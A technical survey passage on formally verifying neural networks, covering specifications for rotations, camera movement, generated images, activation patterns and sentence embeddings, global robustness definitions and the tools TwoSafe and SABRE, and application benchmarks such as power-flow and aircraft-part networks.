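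Mohapatra and colleagues built such layers for several kinds of change. For brightness b and contrast c, a pixel x becomes ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1) with y = (1 + c)x + b, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. On one CIFAR-10 network, they measured how far an image's hue could shift around the colour wheel while the label provably stayed the same. Boxes with separate limits for each pixel gave an average of 1.7 degrees. The extra layer raised this to 21 degrees, and splitting the range as well raised it to 58. A search for counterexamples succeeded at 87 degrees on average, so the true average limit lies between 58 and 87 degrees.

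Rotation is harder because each pixel depends on the angle in a complicated way. To find a pixel of the rotated image, a program turns the pixel's position back into the original image, where it usually lands between four pixels, and takes a weighted average of them. Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, enclose the result between two straight lines, one below and one above the pixel's value at every angle. Their example for one pixel of a digit, with the angle φ between 0 and 45 degrees, goes as follows:

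1. They compute the pixel's value at five random angles: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. They find the best straight line that is not above any of these values, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ. This line is not yet a valid lower bound. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, and no pixel can be brighter than 1.
3. From a limit on how fast the pixel can change with the angle, they compute how far the line can rise above the true value anywhere in the range. The answer is at most 0.10.
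4. They lower the line by that amount. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, holds for every angle in the range.

The lines for all pixels share the same φ, so the verifier can no longer freely combine one pixel's value at 5 degrees with another's at 40. This makes a large difference to the share of correctly classified images that the verifier can prove robust:

| Change | Proven with boxes | Proven with straight lines |
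|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 0% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° with slight shearing | 0% | 54.2% |

Linear bounds still include some images that no rotation produces. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier uses one set of linear bounds for a whole set of images, its proof also covers every blend of those images. A blend of an upright 1 and a 1 lying on its side is a plus sign, so a verifier is unlikely to prove a network robust over a wide range of angles at once. The team therefore worked in steps of half a degree and divided each step into 100 parts. For one MNIST network, this raised the average proven rotation from 0.6 degrees to 46, close to the 51 degrees at which their search found errors. For a CIFAR-10 network the gap remained wide,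 with proofs reaching 15 degrees and the search finding errors at 38.

For the MNIST network in these experiments, training against small pixel changes gave little protection against movement by itself, but it made robustness to movement easier to verify when combined with training on shifted digits. Balunovic and colleagues shifted digits by up to two pixels at random and found an error for 52% of images on an ordinary network. Pixel training reduced this to only 45.5%, whereas training on shifted digits reduced it to 4%. Combining the two reduced it to 1% and raised the share of images proven robust to shifts from 46.5%, with shifted digits alone, to 77%.

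*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces each straight line with several connected pieces, which follow the pixel's value more closely. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA moved the calculation to graphics processors and report better precision and speed than earlier tools. Airbus's involvement suggests that engineers want proofs of this kind.

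### A camera that moves by a hundredth of a millimetre

The competition's MetaRoom benchmark uses the simplest of these methods, a single box. Its networks recognise 20 kinds of object in indoor scenes. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the proposers used a dense three-dimensional point map to compute what a camera would see from slightly different positions. They then recorded the lowest and highest value of every pixel as the camera moved along one axis or turned about another. The movement has one parameter, but the box has 5,376 dimensions, one for each of the three colour values in each pixel of a 32 by 56 image.

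The movements are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. The first is a hundredth of a millimetre, and the second shifts the view of an object two metres away by slightly less than that. Covering one centimetre of movement would take 500 such ranges end to end, and covering a one-degree turn would take 2,000. A robot's camera presumably shakes by far more than this even when the robot is standing still.

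Even these boxes contain images that no camera movement produces. Each pixel shows the nearest point of the map in its direction, so its colour can switch abruptly as the camera moves. If ten pixels each switch once during a movement, the camera produces at most 11 images, but the box contains all 1,024 combinations of old and new colours and every mixture in between.

An unsat verdict is still informative because, if the recorded limits are right, the box contains every image from the actual movement. A sat verdict is much weaker because it shows only that the network mislabels some image in the box. The competition rightly accepts that image as a counterexample, since the box is the specification, but a robot's designer would have to check whether any camera position produces it. The proposers call the boxes a simplification of their earlier work on movements with one parameter.

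### Images from a generator

For changes without a formula, researchers can use a generator, which is a network that turns a few numbers, called latent variables, into an image. They join the generator G to the network f that they want to verify, and prove:

for every z in the allowed latent range: f(G(z)) meets the output condition

The verifier now searches a handful of dimensions instead of thousands, and every input it considers is an image that the generator can produce.

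One example of this method is the taxiway network behind LinearizeNN, which Ladner and colleagues trace to a paper called *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Its four inputs include the aircraft's position and heading, so an engineer can specify a range of positions instead of pixel values. A specification can therefore cover a whole region of the taxiway, including views that nobody has photographed.

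The team behind Marabou, the verifier that followed Reluplex, proposed the distortion-shift benchmark, which joins a generator to a classifier of MNIST digits. The generator takes a fixed image and a few latent variables that describe a distortion, and it returns the distorted image. In this benchmark the distortion is shearing, which slants the digit. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for all latent values near a typical distortion. Shearing has an exact formula, and Balunovic and colleagues verify it directly, so a generator isn't strictly necessary here. But using shearing lets anyone compare the generator's output with correctly sheared digits, which isn't possible for fog or worn paint.

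The cGAN benchmark uses a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones while a generator learns to fool it. The generator takes a requested distance to a vehicle and four latent variables for the surroundings. The discriminator scores how real the resulting image looks and estimates the distance to the vehicle. The specification requires this estimate to stay close to the requested distance.

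A proof of this shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other. The image may not show a vehicle at that distance, or any vehicle at all, because it is checked only by a network from the same training process. The specification also doesn't constrain the realism score. cGAN is a reasonable test of whether verifiers can handle generators, which is its stated purpose, but a carmaker would need an independent measurement of the distance in the images.

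### What a proof about generated images is worth

A generator can produce images that never occur in reality and fail to produce images that do. Unrealistic images mostly cause false alarms, since a verifier may report a counterexample that no camera would record. Images that don't match their descriptions do more harm. Suppose the generator's input places an aircraft two metres right of the centre line, but the image shows it two metres left. A proof that the controller steers left on that image then shows that it steers away from the centre line, even though the specification treats this as correct.

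Missing images are more dangerous because nothing in the verdict shows that they are missing. If the generator can't produce images of a wet taxiway, the proof doesn't cover wet taxiways, however wide the latent range. In a strict sense, almost every real photograph is missing. A generator with four input numbers can produce at most a four-dimensional surface of images within a space of thousands of dimensions, and ordinary camera noise is enough to move a photograph off that surface.

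A useful test of coverage therefore needs a tolerance. The designer could take photographs that played no part in training the generator, each with a known position and heading. For each one, a search would fix those two inputs at their true values and vary the others until the generated image was as close as possible to the photograph. If every pixel then differed by at most r, the photograph would fall under a stronger specification:

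for every allowed z and every pixel change d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ r: f(G(z) + d) meets the output condition

If 1,000 randomly chosen photographs all passed, then with 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of other photographs from the same source would fail. The search may miss the best match, so the test can understate the coverage but not overstate it. However, the stronger specification brings back the thousands of pixel inputs that the generator was meant to remove. The competition's descriptions of its three generator benchmarks don't include any test of coverage.

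### Patterns of active neurons

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* avoids both formulas and generators. It defines the allowed inputs by their effect inside the network. A neural activation pattern is a list of neurons that have to be active, meaning that their ReLU receives a positive number, and a list of neurons that have to be inactive. An input follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in the required state. The specification is:

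for every x that follows the pattern for class c: the network assigns x to class c

The method finds the pattern for a digit by running all of that digit's training images through the network. A neuron goes on the active list if it is active for at least a fraction δ of the images, and on the inactive list if it is inactive for at least that fraction. Lowering δ puts more neurons on the lists, so fewer inputs follow the pattern. It also makes verification easier, because the verifier doesn't have to consider both cases for a ReLU whose state the pattern fixes.

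The paper reports, for each digit, how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images follow the pattern. Added up over all ten digits, the figures are:

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases in which an image follows another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

For the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, Marabou proved the specification over the entire input space, with no limit on the distance from a known image. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of ones, the 84% given in the paper's summary. The figure for all digits is 78%. Pixel balls small enough to verify cover essentially no unseen images, so either figure is a large improvement.

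*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* makes the patterns cover more inputs by removing neurons that the proof doesn't need. Its most thorough method removes one neuron at a time, reruns the verifier, and restores the neuron if the proof fails or takes longer than five minutes. For the digit 1, this cut the pattern from 745 neurons to 491 and raised its coverage of test images from 70% to 98.6%, but took 745 runs of the verifier. A faster method that removes neurons in random groups reached 93.7% coverage with 27 runs. The results for 0 and 4, the other digits in the main comparison, are similar. The starting coverage of 70% doesn't match the 84% in the earlier paper, although both figures are for the same network and the same δ, so the size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain.

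### Can a network define its own specification?

The obvious objection is that the network under test partly determines which inputs the specification covers. In the small classifier, the neuron that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) is inactive at (0.5, 0.5). If the specification allows only inputs within 0.2 of that point that leave this neuron inactive, the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.1, which is at least 0.5, and the property holds. The counterexample at (0.7, 0.3) still exists, but the specification excludes it because it activates the neuron.

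*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* did the same with seven MNIST instances from the 2021 competition, all with known counterexamples. When the inputs were restricted to those matching the patterns for δ = 0.99, Marabou proved all seven instances at the original radius of 0.05 and six at 0.3. These proofs are correct, but the network is as vulnerable as before because an attacker can still use inputs that don't match the pattern.

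A specification can also have high coverage and still be uninformative. For example, the set of all inputs that the network labels as 1 covers every test image of a 1 that the network classifies correctly. But proving that the network labels everything in this set as 1 tells us nothing, because that is how the set is defined. Removing neurons from a pattern for as long as the proof still succeeds moves the allowed set towards this one. A compact pattern may still reveal something about how the network works, but its coverage can't show that it describes the digit 1 rather than whatever the network labels as 1.

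The proof also adds little for a single image, because checking whether the image follows a pattern requires running the network, which already gives the predicted label. A statistical result could help a user more. At δ = 0.99, no image can follow two patterns, and of the 7,839 test images that follow one, 7,815 (99.7%) have the matching label. A system could sensibly accept the predictions for those 7,839 images and refer the other 2,161 to a person, but the justification would be the test count rather than the verifier's proof.

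A specification should ideally exist before the network does, so that engineers can use it to reject a bad network or compare two candidates. Activation patterns can't do this, because a retrained network has different neurons and needs new patterns. Researchers could partly answer this objection with independent evidence, by drawing random images from a proven region and asking people what they show, as Tramèr and colleagues did for altered digits. If most of the images looked like ones, the claim to have defined the digit would be much stronger.

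There is no proof yet for larger networks. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, but could not verify them. The patterns excluded every adversarial image in its tests. However, the attacks were apparently designed only to change the label, and an attacker who knew the pattern could also try to make the image match it.

### Boxes around sentences

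Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so the proposers of safeNLP worked with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from sentences, with similar numbers for similar meanings. According to Ladner and colleagues, the proposers changed letters and words in each sentence and used the language model Vicuna to reword it. They converted all the versions into points with 30 coordinates and found the smallest box containing those points. The specification requires a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons to give every point in the box the same answer, for instance that the user is asking whether the chatbot is human.

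Hardly any point in such a box can be the embedding of a sentence, because there are only finitely many sentences of a given length and the box contains infinitely many points. A more practical problem is that a 30-dimensional box may extend far from the paraphrases. The largest ball that fits into a 30-dimensional cube fills about one fifty-trillionth of its volume, and the rest lies towards the corners. If the paraphrases form a rounded cluster, nearly the whole box is far from any of them.

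A person can look at an image that breaks a property, but a safeNLP counterexample is harder to interpret because it is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. An unsat verdict covers all the generated paraphrases and any other sentence whose embedding falls inside the box, but it applies only to the small classifier, not to the much larger model that computes the embeddings. The proposers also trained the classifiers against attacks within these boxes, so a high share of proofs doesn't show how the classifiers handle other kinds of rewording.

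Two measurements would show how well the boxes match meaning. Researchers could collect new paraphrases written by people and count how many fall inside the original sentence's box. They could also look for sentences inside the box that mean something else. For example, asking whether a film character is a robot takes nearly the same words as asking whether the chatbot is one. If both questions fall into one box, the specification requires the classifier to get one of them wrong.

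## Can robustness be required of every input?

A proof about one image, or about every small rotation of it, doesn't cover the network's other inputs. Global robustness requires a network to be robust on all inputs in a domain, including those in no dataset. No useful classifier can satisfy its simplest form, so researchers have weakened it in several ways. In 2026 a new tool proved weakened versions for networks with up to 500 ReLUs.

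### Why the simplest definition fails

The obvious extension of local robustness is to require it around every input in a domain D:

for every x and x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ f gives x and x′ the same class

In a connected domain, only a network that gives every input the same class satisfies the definition. Suppose that a network assigns input a to class A and input b to a different class B, and that the domain D is a box, so it contains the straight line from a to b. A series of steps no longer than ε leads along this line from a to b. If the requirement held, no step would change the class, and a and b would have the same class. They don't, so at least one step leads from one class to another and violates the requirement, however small ε is. The same argument works in any connected domain, because a chain of such steps links any two of its points.

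If the scores change continuously with the input, as they do in a ReLU network, we also know that the violations lie along the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score. The small two-input classifier assigns (0.5, 0.5) to A and (0.7, 0.3) to B. On the line between them, the margin passes through zero at (0.6125, 0.3875), and inputs just before and just after this point get different classes. A classifier of digits has to change its answer somewhere between a 1 and a 7, so a violation at the boundary isn't a defect.

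### Exempting low-confidence inputs

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, exempt the inputs on which the network is unsure. They use softmax, a function that turns the scores s1 to sn into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s1) + … + e^(sn))

The confidence, conf(x), is the largest of these numbers. Two classes tie at the decision boundary, so neither can have more than 0.5 there, and any threshold τ above 0.5 exempts the boundary itself:

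for every x and x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ ⇒ f gives x and x′ the same class

The same scheme covers fairness, with pairs of people who differ in a sensitive attribute such as age but are otherwise similar.

For the small classifier, take the unit square as the domain and let the two inputs change by d1 and d2, each by at most ε. The sum x1 + x2 is never negative, so its ReLU passes on the full change d1 + d2. The other ReLU passes on a fraction λ of the change d1 − d2, with λ between 0 and 1. The margin therefore changes by

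(d1 + d2) − 4λ(d1 − d2) = (1 − 4λ)d1 + (1 + 4λ)d2

which is at most 3ε + 5ε = 8ε, reached at λ = 1. At ε = 0.1, every input with a margin above 0.8 keeps class A throughout the surrounding box, and every input with a margin below −0.8 keeps class B. With two classes, a margin of 0.8 corresponds to a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%. A lower threshold would fail: (0.44, 0.44) belongs to A with slightly less confidence than that, and (0.54, 0.34) belongs to B. One short calculation thus covers every confident input in the square, but 47% of the square is at or below the threshold.

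Largely the same group now considers this definition too strict. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photograph that a network classifies as a dog with 95% confidence, but as a cat with 60% confidence after a few pixels change. The 2024 definition counts this as a violation, although a system that rejects answers below 80% confidence would discard the second answer. Their symmetric version requires the same class only if both inputs have a confidence above τ. For the small classifier, a violation would then have to take the margin from above 0.4 to below −0.4, or the reverse. The required confidence falls to 60%, and only 21% of the square is at or below it.

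The symmetric version allows an attack that the stricter 2024 definition rules out. The small classifier assigns (0.2, 0.2) to A with 57% confidence and (0.3, 0.1), which is 0.1 away, to B with 62%. A system that rejects answers below 60% confidence would refuse the original input but accept the altered one. Under the 2024 definition, a confident answer guarantees that no input within ε has a different class, so a user can rely on the answer without knowing what the input looked like before an attack.

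### Bounding the outputs or sampling a generator

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* uses a definition without classes. It limits how far one output, f_ℓ, may change:

for every x and x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ |f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x′)| ≤ δ

The small classifier satisfies this definition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.8 if we treat its margin as its output. The definition suits controllers, such as adaptive cruise control, whose commands shouldn't change drastically between similar situations. Someone who knows the application still has to choose δ.

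Fijalkow and Gupta proposed in 2019 to replace the domain with the images that a generator can produce. They use a separate generator G_c for each class c and draw its latent variables z at random. The classifier has to satisfy, for every class:

P(for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖∞ ≤ ε: f assigns G_c(z′) to class c) ≥ 1 − q

The permitted share of failures, q, can't reasonably be zero, because some generated images are unclear even to people. Five people correctly identified 96 of 100 generated digits, and 89 of those 96 were clear to everyone. Fijalkow and Gupta also trained two generators on separate sets of about 17,000 images per digit, and found that classifiers scored nearly the same on images from both. This suggests that the choice of training images matters little if they come from one source, but the scores could also match because both generators omit the same kinds of image.

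Checking the definition means drawing many values of z and verifying local robustness around each. About 10,000 draws give a precision of one percentage point. At a minute per proof, that takes a week of computation for one classifier, which Fijalkow and Gupta considered infeasible with the verifiers of the time. They searched for counterexamples instead, which took less than a minute.

### Two copies of one network

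A counterexample to a global property is a pair of inputs, and the network need not be wrong on either one alone. In computer science, a condition that compares several runs of a program is a hyperproperty, and one that compares two runs is a 2-safety property.

To check such a property with an ordinary verifier, Athavale and colleagues placed two copies of the network side by side in 2024, a method called self-composition. For the small classifier, the joint network has four inputs and calculates both margins. The query for class A at ε = 0.1 asks for two points x and x′ in the unit square such that

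|x1 − x1′| ≤ 0.1, |x2 − x2′| ≤ 0.1, m(x) > 0.8 and m(x′) ≤ 0

The verdict is unsat, and a similar query settles class B.

The 2024 tool runs on Marabou and can also search for the lowest confidence at which it can prove a network robust. Marabou did not support softmax, so the team used a linear approximation. According to the 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues, the approximation's error grows with the number of classes and can reach 0.40 with five classes, which leads to false counterexamples. The group had tested the method only on networks with up to 15 ReLUs.

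The doubled number of ReLUs makes verification harder, and so does the size of the domain. Over the unit square, the small classifier's margin ranges from −3.1 at (1, 0) to 1.9 at (1, 1). A verifier that bounds the two copies separately shows only that both margins lie in this range, so it can't rule out a difference of 5. A smaller ε wouldn't help, because these bounds don't depend on it.

A verifier that tracks the difference between the copies computes a much tighter bound. At ε = 0.1, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 change by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so the margin changes by at most 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 1, which is close to the true limit of 0.8.

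### TwoSafe

TwoSafe, the tool that Athavale and colleagues presented in June 2026, tracks both runs and the difference between them. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it represents the two values as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b′

where a, b and b′ each range from −1 to 1. Changing a moves both values together, while b and b′ move them separately, by up to 0.1 relative to each other. These formulas produce exactly the pairs in the range that differ by at most 0.1, and the team checked the proof of this with the proof assistant Isabelle. A set of points described by such formulas is a zonotope.

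TwoSafe carries the formulas through the layers and adds a variable for the approximation error wherever a ReLU is unstable. At the output, it checks every pair of different classes. A class with a confidence above τ must lead every other class by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)) points, or 2.2 for τ = 90%. If no values of the variables give the two runs different winners with the required leads, the property holds. Otherwise, TwoSafe splits the range of one variable and repeats the check. Splitting the input range at 0.5 instead would be unsound, because neither half would contain both members of a pair such as 0.49 and 0.51.

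The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each version within two hours. The team tested no threshold below 60%.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | 2024 definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% | 60% |
| Particle classification at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90% | 80% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70% | 60% |
| Human activity from sensor data | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% | 60% |
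| Human activity from sensor data | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

The older tool succeeded only on the bar exam network. On the others it ran out of time or memory or reported false counterexamples.

The activity network is the most impressive case because the proofs cover its entire normalised input space and took less than 13 seconds each. An ε of 0.01 is 1/200 of each input's range. At this radius and a threshold of 60%, TwoSafe found a genuine counterexample to the symmetric version. The network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which also makes other verification problems easier, so networks of this size trained without it may be harder to verify. ACAS Xu has fewer ReLUs but more layers, and its symmetric proof at 60% took nearly two hours and 168,798 splits.

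The ACAS Xu result is weaker than it looks in the table. It covers all angles but only narrow bands of distance and speed, apparently those of property 2, in which the intruder is distant and much slower. TwoSafe also found no input in this region with a confidence above the threshold. If there is none, the property is true only because it applies to no inputs. ACAS Xu's scores rank five options and weren't designed as probabilities. If the scores were nearly equal, each option would have a confidence of about 20%. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they kept the network because it is widely used and sufficiently complex. They had no standard set of global robustness problems to use instead.

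### Splitting on differences

SABRE, the tool presented in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* in August 2026, applies branch and bound to the difference between the two runs. It splits on whether a ReLU's input is larger in the first run or in the second, rather than on the input's sign. If the input is larger in the first run, the output there is at least as large as in the second, and the outputs differ by no more than the inputs do. This narrows the possible difference but doesn't determine it exactly, so SABRE is incomplete: some uncertainty can remain after it has split on every neuron.

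The experiments covered 817 problems on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. RaVeN, an earlier tool that doesn't split, solved 115 of them, and SABRE solved another 204, for a total of 39%. Two variants that split on individual ReLUs added only 93 and 98 to RaVeN's total. On CIFAR-10, however, they added 28 and 31, compared with 23 for SABRE. Their advantage there came from the smallest radius, 1/256, and SABRE was ahead at 3/256.

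In another experiment, verification quickly became harder as more inputs were allowed to change. When the share that could change rose from an eighth to all of them, the average number of unstable ReLUs rose from 17 to 406, out of 2,068, and the number of problems SABRE solved fell from 41 to 24.

For image classifiers, these "global" robustness problems cover little more of the image space than local robustness does, although they compare two free inputs. The domain D is a box around one image, with a half-width of at most 12/256, or about 0.05. Even the closest MNIST test images are too far apart for such a box to contain two of them. Because the domain is so small, SABRE's larger networks don't mean that it scales better than TwoSafe.

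### Probabilities instead of proofs

Mu and Lim also want a statement about untested inputs, but they settle for a probability. They define "tower robustness" as the probability that a network correctly classifies x′, a random point within ε of a random input x from the population.

Their method takes random neighbours of each test image and uses a statistical test to decide whether at most a share κ of all its neighbours is misclassified. The test has an error rate of α. If a share p of the images passes, tower robustness is at least

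(1 − κ)(p − α)/(1 + α)

apart from the sampling error in p. With the default values κ = α = 0.1, even a perfect network can't get a bound above 74%. Smaller values raise this ceiling but require more samples. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best of six networks reached a lower bound of just over 90.6%.

This figure is a probability under random disturbances, whereas a global proof also covers disturbances chosen by an attacker. Around (0.5, 0.5) at ε = 0.12, a random disturbance leaves the small classifier's prediction unchanged 99.8% of the time, but an attacker who knows the network can change it every time. For sensor noise that resembles random sampling, the probability may be the more useful number. It also takes the correct label into account, applies to networks far too large for TwoSafe, and counts only inputs near realistic images. Researchers can combine it with local proofs, since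 Mu and Lim show that certified accuracy estimates a lower bound on tower robustness.

### Which inputs the guarantee covers

If a network is proved to meet the 2024 definition, every prediction it makes with confidence above τ is robust at ε. The system calculates the confidence of each new input anyway, so identifying these predictions in operation requires no further verification. This is most valuable for networks, including many controllers, that have a few physical inputs, such as distances and speeds, and where most combinations within the permitted ranges could occur.

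Images are different because almost every point in a pixel domain is noise. Boxes of radius 0.1 around a trillion digit images would together fill less than one part in 10^535 of the space of 784-pixel images. A global property also covers the noise, so two confident answers on meaningless patterns can make it false for the whole network. The counterexample would be correct but would matter little to someone who wants to read handwriting. Restricting the property to images produced by a generator avoids this problem but leaves out real images that the generator can't produce.

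The confidence threshold can exclude inputs that matter. A network may well give a low-confidence answer for an image of a partly hidden pedestrian, and the guarantee then doesn't apply. This gap is acceptable if the system can slow down or ask a person for help, but not if it has to act on the answer. A confident answer can also be robust but wrong, as with local certificates.

Thresholds also aren't comparable between networks. If a developer doubles both scores of the small classifier, every prediction stays the same, but the confidence required at ε = 0.1 rises from 69% to 83%. Dividing the original scores by ten lowers it to 52%. The same 47% of the square is exempt in all three cases. A better basis for comparison would be the share of realistic inputs above the threshold, which anyone can measure by running the network on a test set.

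## What do specifications taken from applications require?

A researcher can define local or global robustness without knowing what a network is for, but applications add requirements that depend on its purpose. For example, an estimate of a part's remaining life shouldn't rise as the part wears out, and a power line shouldn't carry more than its limit. Five of the competition's benchmarks take their conditions from tasks like these. None provides a complete safety argument. Mostly, they lack evidence about the system around the network, which a faster verifier can't supply.

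### The remaining life of an aircraft part

Collins Aerospace's three networks estimate how long a component such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump will last, so that an airline can replace it when it is worn and not on a fixed schedule. The inputs are sensor readings from several successive moments, 400 to 800 numbers in all, and the output is one number. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property. If f is the network and x a recorded input, they amount to the following:

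- **Robustness:** if 2 to 16 of the inputs change by up to a set percentage (between 5% and 40%), the estimate stays within a tolerance τ, so |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ.
- **Monotonicity:** if readings shift by 5% to 20% in one direction, the estimate moves the right way. For a shift towards more wear, f(x′) ≤ f(x).
- **If-then:** if all inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range, so l ≤ x ≤ u ⇒ a ≤ f(x) ≤ b.

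Only the if-then properties compare the estimate with anything outside the network. If the network wrongly estimates that a worn bearing will last another 500 hours, the other two properties can still hold.

The monotonicity property is also weaker than true monotonicity, because it compares each shifted input only with the recorded input. Suppose the estimate is 100 hours at the recorded input, 90 after a 5% shift towards more wear and 95 after a 10% shift. Both shifted estimates are below 100, so the property holds, even though the estimate rises from 90 to 95 as wear increases. To rule this out, a specification has to compare any two inputs in the range, which takes two runs of the network.

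Overestimating a part's remaining life matters more than underestimating it, because a part that fails in service is worse than one replaced early. An if-then property can express this with only an upper limit, requiring the estimate f(x) to be at most b when the readings x clearly indicate wear.

Seven of the 13 tools settled all 62 instances in 2026, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. The counterexamples don't necessarily reveal defects, because a script generates the local properties around random test points, and some of these properties allow readings to change by 40%.

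### Database lookups and video quality

The 11 NN4Sys networks replace parts of ordinary computer systems. Two of them are learned indexes, which predict where a record is in a sorted list so that the database only has to search nearby. Each specification pairs an interval of keys with an interval of positions. Suppose the true positions of the keys between k1 and k2 run from p1 to p2, and a verifier proves

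k1 ≤ x ≤ k2 ⇒ p2 − E ≤ f(x) ≤ p1 + E

Every key in the interval has a true position between p1 and p2, so the prediction is at most E places off. Searching E places in each direction will always find the record.

This fully proves a property that a database user needs. But the stored keys form a finite list, so the database could also find the largest error on them by running the network once on each key. The proof adds information only about other values in the interval, which matters, for instance, when someone looks up a key that isn't stored.

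Four networks estimate cardinality, the number of rows that a query will return, which helps a database choose a fast way to answer it. Five choose the bitrate, and so the picture quality, of streamed video. Besides limits on the error, their specifications require monotonicity:

x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

For example, a search for customers under 40 can't return fewer rows than a search for customers under 30. Mistakes in these tasks usually waste time or reduce picture quality and don't endanger anyone.

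The main simplification replaces the original tree of small index networks with one larger network, so the proofs don't apply to a database that still uses the tree. To verify the tree, an engineer could first prove which small network handles a given range of keys, then prove that network's error limit on the range.

α,β-CROWN proved all 194 NN4Sys instances in 2026, so every property in this benchmark appears to be true. The proposers chose the specifications both to cover a variety of user needs and to vary the difficulty for verifiers.

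### The physical limits of a power grid

The ml4acopf networks predict solutions to AC optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within a grid's physical limits. The input d lists the active and reactive load, the two components of demand on an alternating-current grid. The specification allows each load to vary around a known case d⁰ and limits the worst violation v:

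for every d with |dᵢ − d⁰ᵢ| ≤ δᵢ: v(f(d), d) ≤ τ

There are four kinds of violation. The first is a power imbalance at a bus, or junction. If generators at a bus produce 70 megawatts, the lines bring in 28 and customers there use 100, then v is 2 megawatts. The other three are breaches of the limits on power lines, generator output and voltage. The network file itself computes v.

A real grid has to make up the missing 2 megawatts, usually from generators held in reserve. An operator could therefore base τ on the available reserve. The proposers instead adjusted δ and τ according to whether a simple attack easily found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 instances and found counterexamples for six more. The 62 proofs show that the violations stay below the chosen limits, but nobody has shown that an operator would accept those limits.

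The proposers also say that the changes in load don't exactly match physical laws. They don't explain how, but one likely problem is that a box lets every load vary independently, whereas hot weather, for example, raises demand across a whole region. A counterexample may be a case that never occurs, as with MetaRoom's boxes of camera images. The box may also contain loads that no generator settings can serve within the limits, because the proposers know only that the central case has a solution.

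Engineers can enforce some limits without a verifier. For example, a program can clip each predicted generator output or voltage to its permitted range, although this may make the power balance worse.

### From one calculation to a whole journey

A controller's output changes the input it receives next, so a property of the whole system has to cover all the states that the network and the machine go through together. A property of the network covers only one calculation, so proving that an ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" in some region doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss each other.

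Consider a car that approaches a wall at up to 3 metres per second while its controller brakes. If d is the distance in metres and v the speed, then one second later

d′ = d − v and v′ = max(v − 1, 0)

The safety requirement is that d never falls below zero. Checking only the present state is not enough, because a car at d = 3 and v = 3 satisfies d ≥ 0 now, but a second later it is at the wall and still moving at 2 metres per second.

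The states with d ≥ 3v all satisfy d ≥ 0, and the next state is always in the same set. After one second, the distance is at least 3v − v = 2v, which is at least 3(v − 1) because v is at most 3. If v is below 1, the car has stopped by then and d′ is still not negative. Checking one step therefore proves that a car that starts in this set never hits the wall.

The cersyve benchmark applies this idea to neural networks. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train a network V to mark a feasible region, the states from which a controller can stay safe indefinitely. A state x belongs to the region if V(x) ≤ 0, and it is safe at that moment if h(x) ≤ 0. If F(x) is the next state under the controller, a verifier has to prove for every x in a bounded state space:

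V(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ h(x) ≤ 0
V(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ V(F(x)) ≤ 0

In the car example, the certificate is V = 3v − d, and h = −d. For each instance, the benchmark's proposers combined the certificate, the controller, the safety limits and the machine's dynamics into one network.

Yang and colleagues found that verifying a fairly small network for a four-dimensional task could take more than two hours. They used mixed integer linear programming, a basic method, because they thought the leading verifiers, designed mostly for image classifiers, were worse on such small problems. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each solved all 12 instances, with time limits averaging about 90 seconds, and reported six proofs and six counterexamples. For each task the proposers supplied one certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after, so the even split probably means that the fine-tuned certificates passed.

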